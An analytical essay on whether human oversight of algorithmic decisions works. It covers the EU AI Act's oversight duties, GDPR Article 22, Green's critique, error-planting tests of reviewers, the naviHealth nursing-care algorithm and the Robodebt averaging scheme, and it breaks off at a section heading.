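Article 14 covers the provider's part. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

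- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Every item describes something the overseer is able to do. A bank's software could have a clear override button that underwriters never press, or press mostly when the software is right. An underwriter can also be aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

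The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

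Deployers must generally keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Overrides can be counted in that time, but it may take longer to find out whether they led to better results. For example, an employer that wanted to know whether overruling a hiring test had produced better workers after a year would need to keep its logs for longer.

### When the duties begin

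These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are meant to show providers how to comply.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates on which the duties will apply. These are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure how they affect real decisions.

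The amendment also softened a general duty on providers and deployers, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Article 26 separately requires training for overseers.

### How a reviewer changes which rules apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives companies a reason to involve a person in decisions. Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The restriction does not apply if a person makes the decision with the software's help.

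A company could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". Data protection regulators have tried to close this gap by saying that human involvement must be meaningful. The UK has its own version of Article 22, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives an example from recruitment in *meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager weighs up the scores and answers of the successful candidates but clicks to reject everyone the software has marked red. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has the power to decide otherwise.

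The same reviewer may therefore have to satisfy both laws. Under the GDPR, the reviewer's involvement determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, while under the AI Act, the reviewer is meant to reduce risk. A reviewer can meet the GDPR's requirement but not the AI Act's by examining every file carefully and still making the decisions worse, as many of the bail judges seem to have done.

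Regulators also have to distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve recommendations without scrutiny, and a high rate of agreement with the system is poor evidence of either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system were right 95% of the time, officers who made no mistakes would agree with it that often. If it were right 80% of the time, officers who agreed with it in 95% of cases would be accepting most of its errors.

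Some guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the software too often. A company worried about this might encourage staff to override the software more, but that would help only if staff could recognise its errors.

### Green's case against oversight duties

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. His argument against all three approaches has six steps:

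1. Governments allow algorithms into important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can tell the algorithm's mistakes from its correct outputs.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly.
4. The condition therefore provides little protection.
5. It still reassures legislators, courts and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
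6. When one of these algorithms does harm, the blame falls on the person at the screen instead of the leaders who chose the system.

For the third step, Green cites research in which London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and others in which training reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Checking an algorithm is difficult partly because an agency usually buys it for predicting better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

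Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He points out that this reasoning is self-defeating, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and using one that does can't be justified by saying it had no effect.

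As an example of shifting blame, he describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and his department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The third step is too strong as a general rule. The bail judges' decisions support it, but the Allegheny screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception, caught many scores that were too low. More recently, merchants at a retail chain raised profit by changing an algorithm's forecasts. The evidence better supports Green's more modest claim that an agency should assume its oversight will fail until it has evidence that the oversight works.

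The fifth step depends on what agencies would have done without the promise of oversight. Green shows officials using oversight to defend their tools. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. This doesn't show that the service would have dropped the algorithm if that defense had been unavailable.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. British regulators held Citigroup's London firm responsible for letting its trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. Whether an oversight duty shifts blame onto the operator depends partly on who the law punishes when oversight fails.

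Green would replace the duty with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. People would decide alone if a decision needed a lot of discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy, while the algorithm would largely make the decision if it was trustworthy and little discretion was needed.

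The proposal is meant for government, and a private lender has no obvious equivalent of a city council to approve its software. The requirement for experimental evidence would be easier to apply to private lenders.

### Replies to Green

The AI Act combines human oversight with requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and security. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. An overseer of an accurate, well-tested system has fewer errors to catch, but each one is harder to find. The Act also bans some uses, although Green considered the bans in the original proposal minimal.

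A second reply is to accept that oversight often fails and try to identify what it needs to work. The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues and gives examples of how each can be missing.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system gives the operator a way to intervene | The controls are too slow or unclear to use in time |
| The operator has the information needed to judge the output | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choice of antidepressant less accurate |
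| The operator has real authority to override | Some local managers in Poland's employment services discouraged or banned overrides of a system that sorted job seekers |
| The operator's intentions fit the role | In a study with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, staff put their company's interests ahead of fairness |

The last example is a particular problem for a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Half of a bank's underwriters could have the skill and authority to correct unfair refusals and still let them stand because they think the bank prefers it. Training them to detect unfairness would not change what they think the bank prefers.

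The EDPS calls these four conditions necessary, but they are probably not sufficient. Most of the bail judges seem to have met all four and still did worse than the algorithm.

The EDPS also agrees with Green that human oversight cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and it wants public evaluation and approval before a system is used. It offers its recommendations as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

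In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects errors and leaves good outputs unchanged, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

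An underwriter could manage a handover from a credit model without achieving synergy with it. If the model crashed, she could prevent a day of bad loans by processing applications by hand. But on an ordinary day, she might overrule so many of the model's good decisions that the bank would do better without her. Most of Green's evidence concerns ordinary days, so it is weaker as an argument against a duty limited to emergencies.

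Part of the disagreement is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues also include developers who watch for declining accuracy over many cases and retrain the model, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. Green might well accept much of that work as institutional oversight. The remaining disagreement is about how much protection to expect from the person who reviews each case.

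### An experiment on uptake and accuracy

In autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's advice. They summarise the experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The participants, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person.

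The researchers chose human estimates that almost matched the model's, so participants got nearly the same advice whichever source they picked. They told participants that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Some participants had to accept the estimate as it stood, while others could adjust it.

Participants who could not adjust the algorithm's estimate chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust it raised this to about 73% and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate on average. The summary does not give the size of the loss.

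Participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to make smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitor failed as a safeguard against large errors.

The result fits Green's argument closely. The promise of human control made the algorithm more attractive but worsened its results. An agency that judged its oversight by how comfortable people felt with the system would have counted this as a success.

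However, the students may have missed the model's largest errors because they knew only what was in the short profiles. If someone with a poor school record did surprisingly well in the test, nothing in the profile would show that the model's low estimate was badly wrong. A caseworker who can phone the applicant has a better chance of spotting such an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a reviewer who knows no more than the model, but weaker evidence about reviewers who have information the model lacks.

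The 7 points also measure a choice between an algorithm and an equally accurate person, so they do not show how many more organisations would buy an algorithm if the law required someone to oversee it.

### Checklists and trials of live reviewers

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test whether an organisation complies with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor would ask whether the overseer has had training, whether someone has told them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In a trial, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors, intervened when necessary and overrode it correctly.

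The difference is much like that between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. The checklist is quick and cheap, and it can reveal that an organisation has trained nobody. But the Citigroup desk would have done well on many checklist items, since its trader had warnings, a "Cancel all" button and the authority to press it.

A trial gives direct evidence but needs people who know how to design and interpret experiments. Its results may not carry over to another workplace, and a new version of the software or a change of staff could make them out of date. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a trial. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result.

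That trigger would miss organisations with complete paperwork but ineffective reviewers, because they would give clear answers to every item. A regulator could instead order trials at a random sample of organisations, or wherever a wrong decision would do the most damage.

Some harms are hard to test by either method. An identity match is either right or wrong, but fairness in lending has several definitions, and a lender cannot satisfy them all at once. Researchers would have to choose one before they could count the overseer's mistakes. Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement after the fact.

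### Planting known errors among real cases

An organisation can run a trial during normal work by planting cases in which the system's decision is known to be wrong. Airport security already does this. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one.

The bank could add invented loan applications with wrong decisions to the underwriters' queue and disable payment on them. This would test real staff, which a scripted scenario does not, and the errors would be deliberate and harmless, unlike Allegheny's faulty scores.

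The bank needs to count more than the errors that underwriters catch. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Let h be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers override, and f the share of correct decisions that they override. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewers reduce the number of errors only when

e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions.

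| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| Overrides 70% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones | 35 | 19 | 34 |
| Overrides 40% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

The reviewer in the second row catches most of the planted errors but more than doubles the total number of errors. A test that measured only h would rank this reviewer above the one in the last row, who leaves far fewer errors. The bank should therefore also plant correct decisions, or have a senior colleague check a sample of the overrides on real files.

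It should also record whether the reviewer chose the right replacement and acted in time.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the estimate of h will be. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

where n is the number of planted errors. The margin is widest when reviewers catch half of them.

| Planted errors | Margin if reviewers catch half |
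|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 percentage points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

About 100 planted errors would give a usable estimate for a team. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in h from 80% to 60% between two periods, the bank would need about 80 planted errors in each period. Detecting a smaller fall would require many more.

Individual scores are harder to estimate than a team score. If ten underwriters each see ten planted errors, the team's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but each person's has a margin of about 30. A ranking of the underwriters based on those results would mostly reflect chance. If the ten are a sample of a much larger staff, differences between people also widen the team's margin. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the 100 cases would give only as much precision as about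 53 independent ones.

The test also takes time. If 1% of files contain planted errors and each underwriter reviews 40 files a day, one underwriter will need 250 working days to review 100 planted errors, and a team of ten will need 25. That is practical for a large lender but not for a small firm that makes a few dozen decisions a year. Small firms would probably have to share results or rely on trials in similar workplaces.

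The choice of planted errors can matter more than their number. If they are obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, h will look too high. The bank could copy real errors that came to light through complaints, but somebody managed to notice those. It should also include errors that follow from known weaknesses in the model, such as its treatment of self-employed applicants.

### What reviewers learn from the test

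Planting errors changes the behaviour that it measures. Suppose the system is wrong in 1 in 200 real cases and the bank adds a planted error for every 50 real files. Reviewers will see errors about five times as often, so they have more reason to look for them. This may be good for the bank's customers, but h is measured while errors are being planted, and it may fall if the bank stops planting them.

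Reviewers can learn from feedback which errors to look for, and the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. But if the bank reports only missed errors, reviewers will learn that it is safer to override. That raises f, which can lead to results like those of the second reviewer in the table. Feedback should also include the correct decisions that reviewers overrode.

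Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If every planted applicant has a new address and no previous loans, an underwriter can get a perfect score by checking those two fields and approving everyone else. The bank would have to vary the cases and occasionally ask staff which ones they suspect. It should also tell staff in advance that planted cases exist, since people who discover a secret test may stop trusting the managers who ask them to report problems.

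Regulators have suggested versions of this method without requiring it. The EDPS recommends "awareness checkpoints", which can include simulated anomalies. *Human review*, from the UK's ICO, lists "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This seems to test whether they stand by a sound judgement, which is slightly different from testing whether they catch an error. The ICO presents these exercises as an option to consider, while its stated expectations include a log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload and a documented sampling method. Neither regulator says how many planted cases to use.

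### When the output is a long sequence of actions

Article 14 fits a system that produces one decision at a time, such as a loan refusal. But to complete a task, a software agent may carry out hundreds of actions, such as reading files, changing code and sending messages. According to Gaube and colleagues, systems that act on their own across several steps are among those that need new forms of oversight.

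Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer who sees only the finished work can either accept a result that probably contains a mistake or reject about 199 good actions to remove one bad one. In practice the reviewer would want to find and fix the error, which takes much longer than accepting or rejecting the whole result.

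If a reviewer had to approve every action separately, they would face 200 requests, of which one on average would be wrong. They could approve them all and be right 99.5% of the time. Doctors who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss warnings for the same reason. The agent could ask for approval only before actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, but someone would have to decide in advance which actions those are.

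Timing also matters more. If the agent makes a mistake at action 40 and the reviewer notices at action 60, the 20 actions in between may have built on it. A stop button prevents further damage but may leave half the records moved from one database to another, which is hard to describe as the "safe state" that Article 14 calls for. The provider would need to build in a way to undo the work, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone.

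A company could still test its reviewers with planted errors by running the agent in a copy of its systems. It would need to count how many actions passed before the reviewer stepped in and check whether the reviewer restored everything the error had affected. If one task takes half an hour to supervise, 100 tasks with one planted error each would take 50 hours. Planting several errors in the same task would save time, but a reviewer who finds the first will probably look harder for the rest, so the results would overstate how well reviewers supervise an agent that seems to be working normally.

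## Care decisions and staff targets at naviHealth

The company naviHealth managed nursing-home stays for American health insurers. Its staff could ask for a patient to stay longer than an algorithm had predicted, but according to internal documents, they had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predictions. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to override a system's decisions. Staff at naviHealth had that power but said they were penalized for using it.

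Ross and Herman (2023) obtained the documents for the health news outlet STAT. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, says naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff an incentive to do so. A lawsuit over the practice was still undecided in September 2026.

### Predicting the length of a recovery

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing facility after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer saves money if the patient goes home sooner.

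Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, founded naviHealth to manage patients' care in the first 60 to 90 days after leaving hospital. The company offered to share the savings with insurers. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought it in May 2020. By 2023 it served plans with more than 15 million members, including plans run by Humana, a rival of UnitedHealth.

Nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed Medicare for unnecessary care, so there was waste to cut. Most patients also want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

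The company's tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million. A case manager enters the diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The tool then estimates the hours of therapy, the length of stay and the discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

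The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay. A tool trained on their stays would learn to predict that people like them will leave early. The company had not published a study of the tool's accuracy.

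### Where staff entered the decision

The process had four steps:

1. The case manager, a clinician such as an occupational therapist, ran the tool and told the patient and the nursing home the tentative discharge date.
2. As the date approached, the case manager gathered the medical records and either pressed for more care or recommended ending payment.
3. A physician reviewer at naviHealth made the final decision.
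4. If the physician ended payment, the patient could appeal to an outside contractor.

Staff could therefore depart from the prediction at the second and third steps. But in 2021, case managers in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were rejecting their recommendations to continue care. Some of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document.

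Staff who handled requests for admission had even less freedom. Until November 2023, they could not approve skilled care for most people who lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to send those requests to a physician, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed this and said it sent complex cases to physicians because they needed a physician's expertise.

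### A target that narrowed

The evidence about the targets comes from company documents and former employees, and the company disputes what the targets meant in practice.

| | Internal documents | Former employees | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Stays within 3% of predicted days in 2022, and less than 1% in 2023 | Managers held individuals to it | The 1% uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
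| After a miss | Managers tracked case managers' results month by month | Questions from supervisors, talk of retraining, and a risk of dismissal | Supervisors looked for the reasons and judged nobody on this figure alone |
| The tool's role | Staff should ask a nursing home that objects, "Why would this patient be any different?" | The prediction became a date to hit | The tool is a guide, and physicians apply Medicare's criteria |

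Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Because she missed several goals, her case does not show what would happen to someone who missed only the length-of-stay target. Most of the other former employees spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check their accounts against their work records.

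*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites Ross and Herman's reporting for the targets and does not independently confirm them. Its own evidence comes from more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business.

Those documents show that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The timing fits the former employees' account, but UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other software in those years. The figures also cover admissions, whereas the 1% target applied to length of stay.

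One slide in the documents describes a care coordinator using nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that if the slide meant the tool decided admissions, the slide was wrong.

### What 1% means for one case manager

The target applied to a group of patients rather than to each one. If the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient could stay longer if others left early.

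The size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose the tool's predictions are right on average, patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days, and everyone stays exactly as long as they need. One case manager whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% target would allow 4.6 extra days.

| Patients in the group | Chance of exceeding 3% | Chance of exceeding 1% |
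|---|---|---|
| 27 | 37% | 46% |
| 500 | 8% | 32% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 2% |

A case manager who made perfect decisions for 27 patients would miss the 1% target almost half the time. The target could be a sensible company-wide check on whether the tool's predictions were still accurate, but for one case manager it would mostly measure her luck with the patients she was given. The company said the target used company-wide data, but one of the documents lists it among an individual case manager's goals for 2023.

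The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days went back to hospital after three, the case manager would presumably gain 14 days to use for other patients, which could help her meet the target.

### When asking for more care costs the reviewer

A penalty for departing from the prediction can change the decisions of someone who cares about patients. Suppose a case manager thinks there is a probability w that the prediction is wrong and the patient needs more time. Let c1 be the harm to the patient of ending care too early, and c2 the harm of a needlessly long stay, such as the risk of infection. By the loan desk's break-even formula, more time is better for the patient on average when

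w > c2/(c1 + c2)

Now suppose the case manager gives the patient's interests full weight but also expects a penalty t each time she departs from the prediction, whether or not she is right. Asking for more time is worthwhile for her only when

w > (c2 + t)/(c1 + c2)

Suppose c1 is 9 and c2 is 1. The patient benefits from an extension if the chance that the prediction is wrong is above 10%. With a penalty of 4, the case manager asks for an extension only if she is more than 50% sure the prediction is wrong, and with a penalty of 7, only if she is more than 80% sure. If the penalty is 9 or more, she won't ask even when she is certain.

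Suppose she has 100 patients near their predicted dates. She puts the chance that the prediction is wrong at 5% for 20 of them, 30% for 30, 60% for 30 and 90% for the remaining 20. If her estimates are accurate, 46 need more time. The table assumes the physician grants every request.

| Penalty | Confidence she needs | Extensions requested | Requests that were right | Patients who lose care they need |
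|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80 | 56% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 72% | 10 |
| 7 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 28 |
| 9 | 100% | 0 | None made | 46 |

As the penalty rises, her override requests become more accurate because she makes only the most obvious ones. A manager who tracked their accuracy would see it rise from 56% to 90% while 27 more patients lost care they needed. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight if staff are afraid to request overrides.

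Even an uncertain penalty can discourage departures. If a case manager values her job at 80 on the same scale and believes each departure adds 5 percentage points to her chance of losing it, the expected penalty is 4. So even if the company is right that it never judged anyone on this target alone, staff could still have been reluctant to ask. Bail judges who fear blame for releasing someone have a similar reason to jail low-risk defendants.

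When a target covers a group of patients, the penalty for extending one patient's stay also depends on the others. A case manager with 27 patients and 459 predicted days could fit a ten-day extension within a 3% allowance, which is almost 14 days, but not within a 1% allowance, which is less than five. Two people with the same injury could get different decisions because one case manager's other patients had recovered slowly that month.

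The company also tracked appeals against each case manager's decisions, which could in principle discourage staff from ending care too soon. But Lynch said that when many patients appealed, her supervisor asked whether she had found out why. She had the impression that managers thought she should have explained more to patients beforehand. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company asked about appeals to find unresolved problems and improve its service.

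### Individual review on paper

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage starting in January 2024. Ross and Herman report that insurers must decide whether care is necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual" and may not rely on software that ignores those circumstances. The agency told the reporters that an insurer may use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

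In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that blanket rules could not replace it. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that tying performance goals to an algorithm would violate that ruling. NaviHealth says its physicians assess each patient individually.

A patient's file could support the company's account even if the staff target had determined the result. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days. The case manager discusses the date on her first visit and again a day or two before the denial, as a company training document instructed, and logs both conversations. She adds the therapist's notes and recommends ending payment. A physician reads and signs the file. The file now shows that two clinicians reviewed the case, and every entry in it may be accurate.

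But the file would not show that the case manager had considered asking for another week and decided against it because of her target, so the physician would see no disagreement. UnitedHealth's statement that physicians make every denial could still be true, because the target affects the case manager's decision before the file reaches the physician.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can continue in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not examine naviHealth. The case manager with 27 patients was short of time, and had 40 patients in one recent week.

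An auditor would learn more by comparing many files than by reading one. If case managers requested fewer extensions after the target narrowed from 3% to 1%, and their patients were just as ill as before, the target would be the likely reason. The Senate subcommittee recommended that the Medicare agency expand its rules to prevent predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. The part of the existing rule that Ross and Herman quote covers the basis for a decision and does not mention staff targets.

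### What successful appeals can show

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that went to appeal.

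The 95% figure applies only to denials that patients appealed, not to all denials. Out of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if all 820 were wrong.

The people who appeal are not a random sample. Some have unusually strong cases, so the success rate of appeals would overstate how often other patients would win. Others have a relative with time to pursue the appeal. Holly Hennessy told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her mother's care. Patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may have equally good cases.

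A reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the hospital may have sent better records with the appeal. Insurers may also differ in how readily they reverse denials. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers' reversal rates for appealed denials of inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. The inspector general concluded only that insurers had denied some patients necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed were a concern.

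The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate, according to Scripps News' *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Even a 90% success rate on appeal would not prove the allegation, for the reasons above. A wrong prediction also does not always cause a wrongful denial. If the tool predicts 17 days and the patient needs 16, the prediction is wrong, but the patient loses no care.

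The inspector general's figures cover admission, so they give little information about patients whose plan stopped paying during a stay. Expedited appeals in Medicare Advantage against the end of rehabilitation services rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, though enrolment also grew.

Winning such an appeal may bring only a few more days of care. Gloria Bent said she won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost a third days later, and the payments ended. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. The company said it may issue repeat denials when something that kept a patient from going home has been resolved, or when it disagrees with the contractor's finding.

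To measure this, investigators would have to follow patients rather than count appeals. In a 2026 letter, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked Humana how many patients who won an appeal later received another notice ending their coverage, and how soon. They requested a reply by 28 July. They also sent similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

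### The lawsuit in late 2026

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They argue that the companies broke their insurance contracts by relying on the tool to deny care. In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to proceed, as reported in Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Parts of two claims remain, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract.

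UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations but admits some facts about individual patients. For example, the company accepts that Gene Lokken's medical records show a fractured leg and ankle, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. The company also argues that the claims fail to the extent that patients did not complete the appeals process.

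The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients in a class action and had made no finding on whether the targets changed anyone's care. In March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360. Records of how often case managers asked for extensions, and what happened to the managers who did, would be better evidence about the targets than successful appeals.

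## Robodebt and the limits of governance design

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used averaged tax data to demand money from welfare recipients, including people who owed nothing. Government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called it "neither fair nor legal".

The effects of naviHealth's targets on patients are still disputed, but the Robodebt inquiry had enough evidence to trace many of the warnings to the point where someone set them aside. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of the findings.

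### How averaging invents a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income.

This example uses simplified rules and invented figures, in Australian dollars. A student can claim a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the benefit. She then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, so her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

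| The 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

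Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry, explains in an article for Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

In 2014, an analysis by the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences, but it should have been enough to stop anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

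### The checks that automation removed

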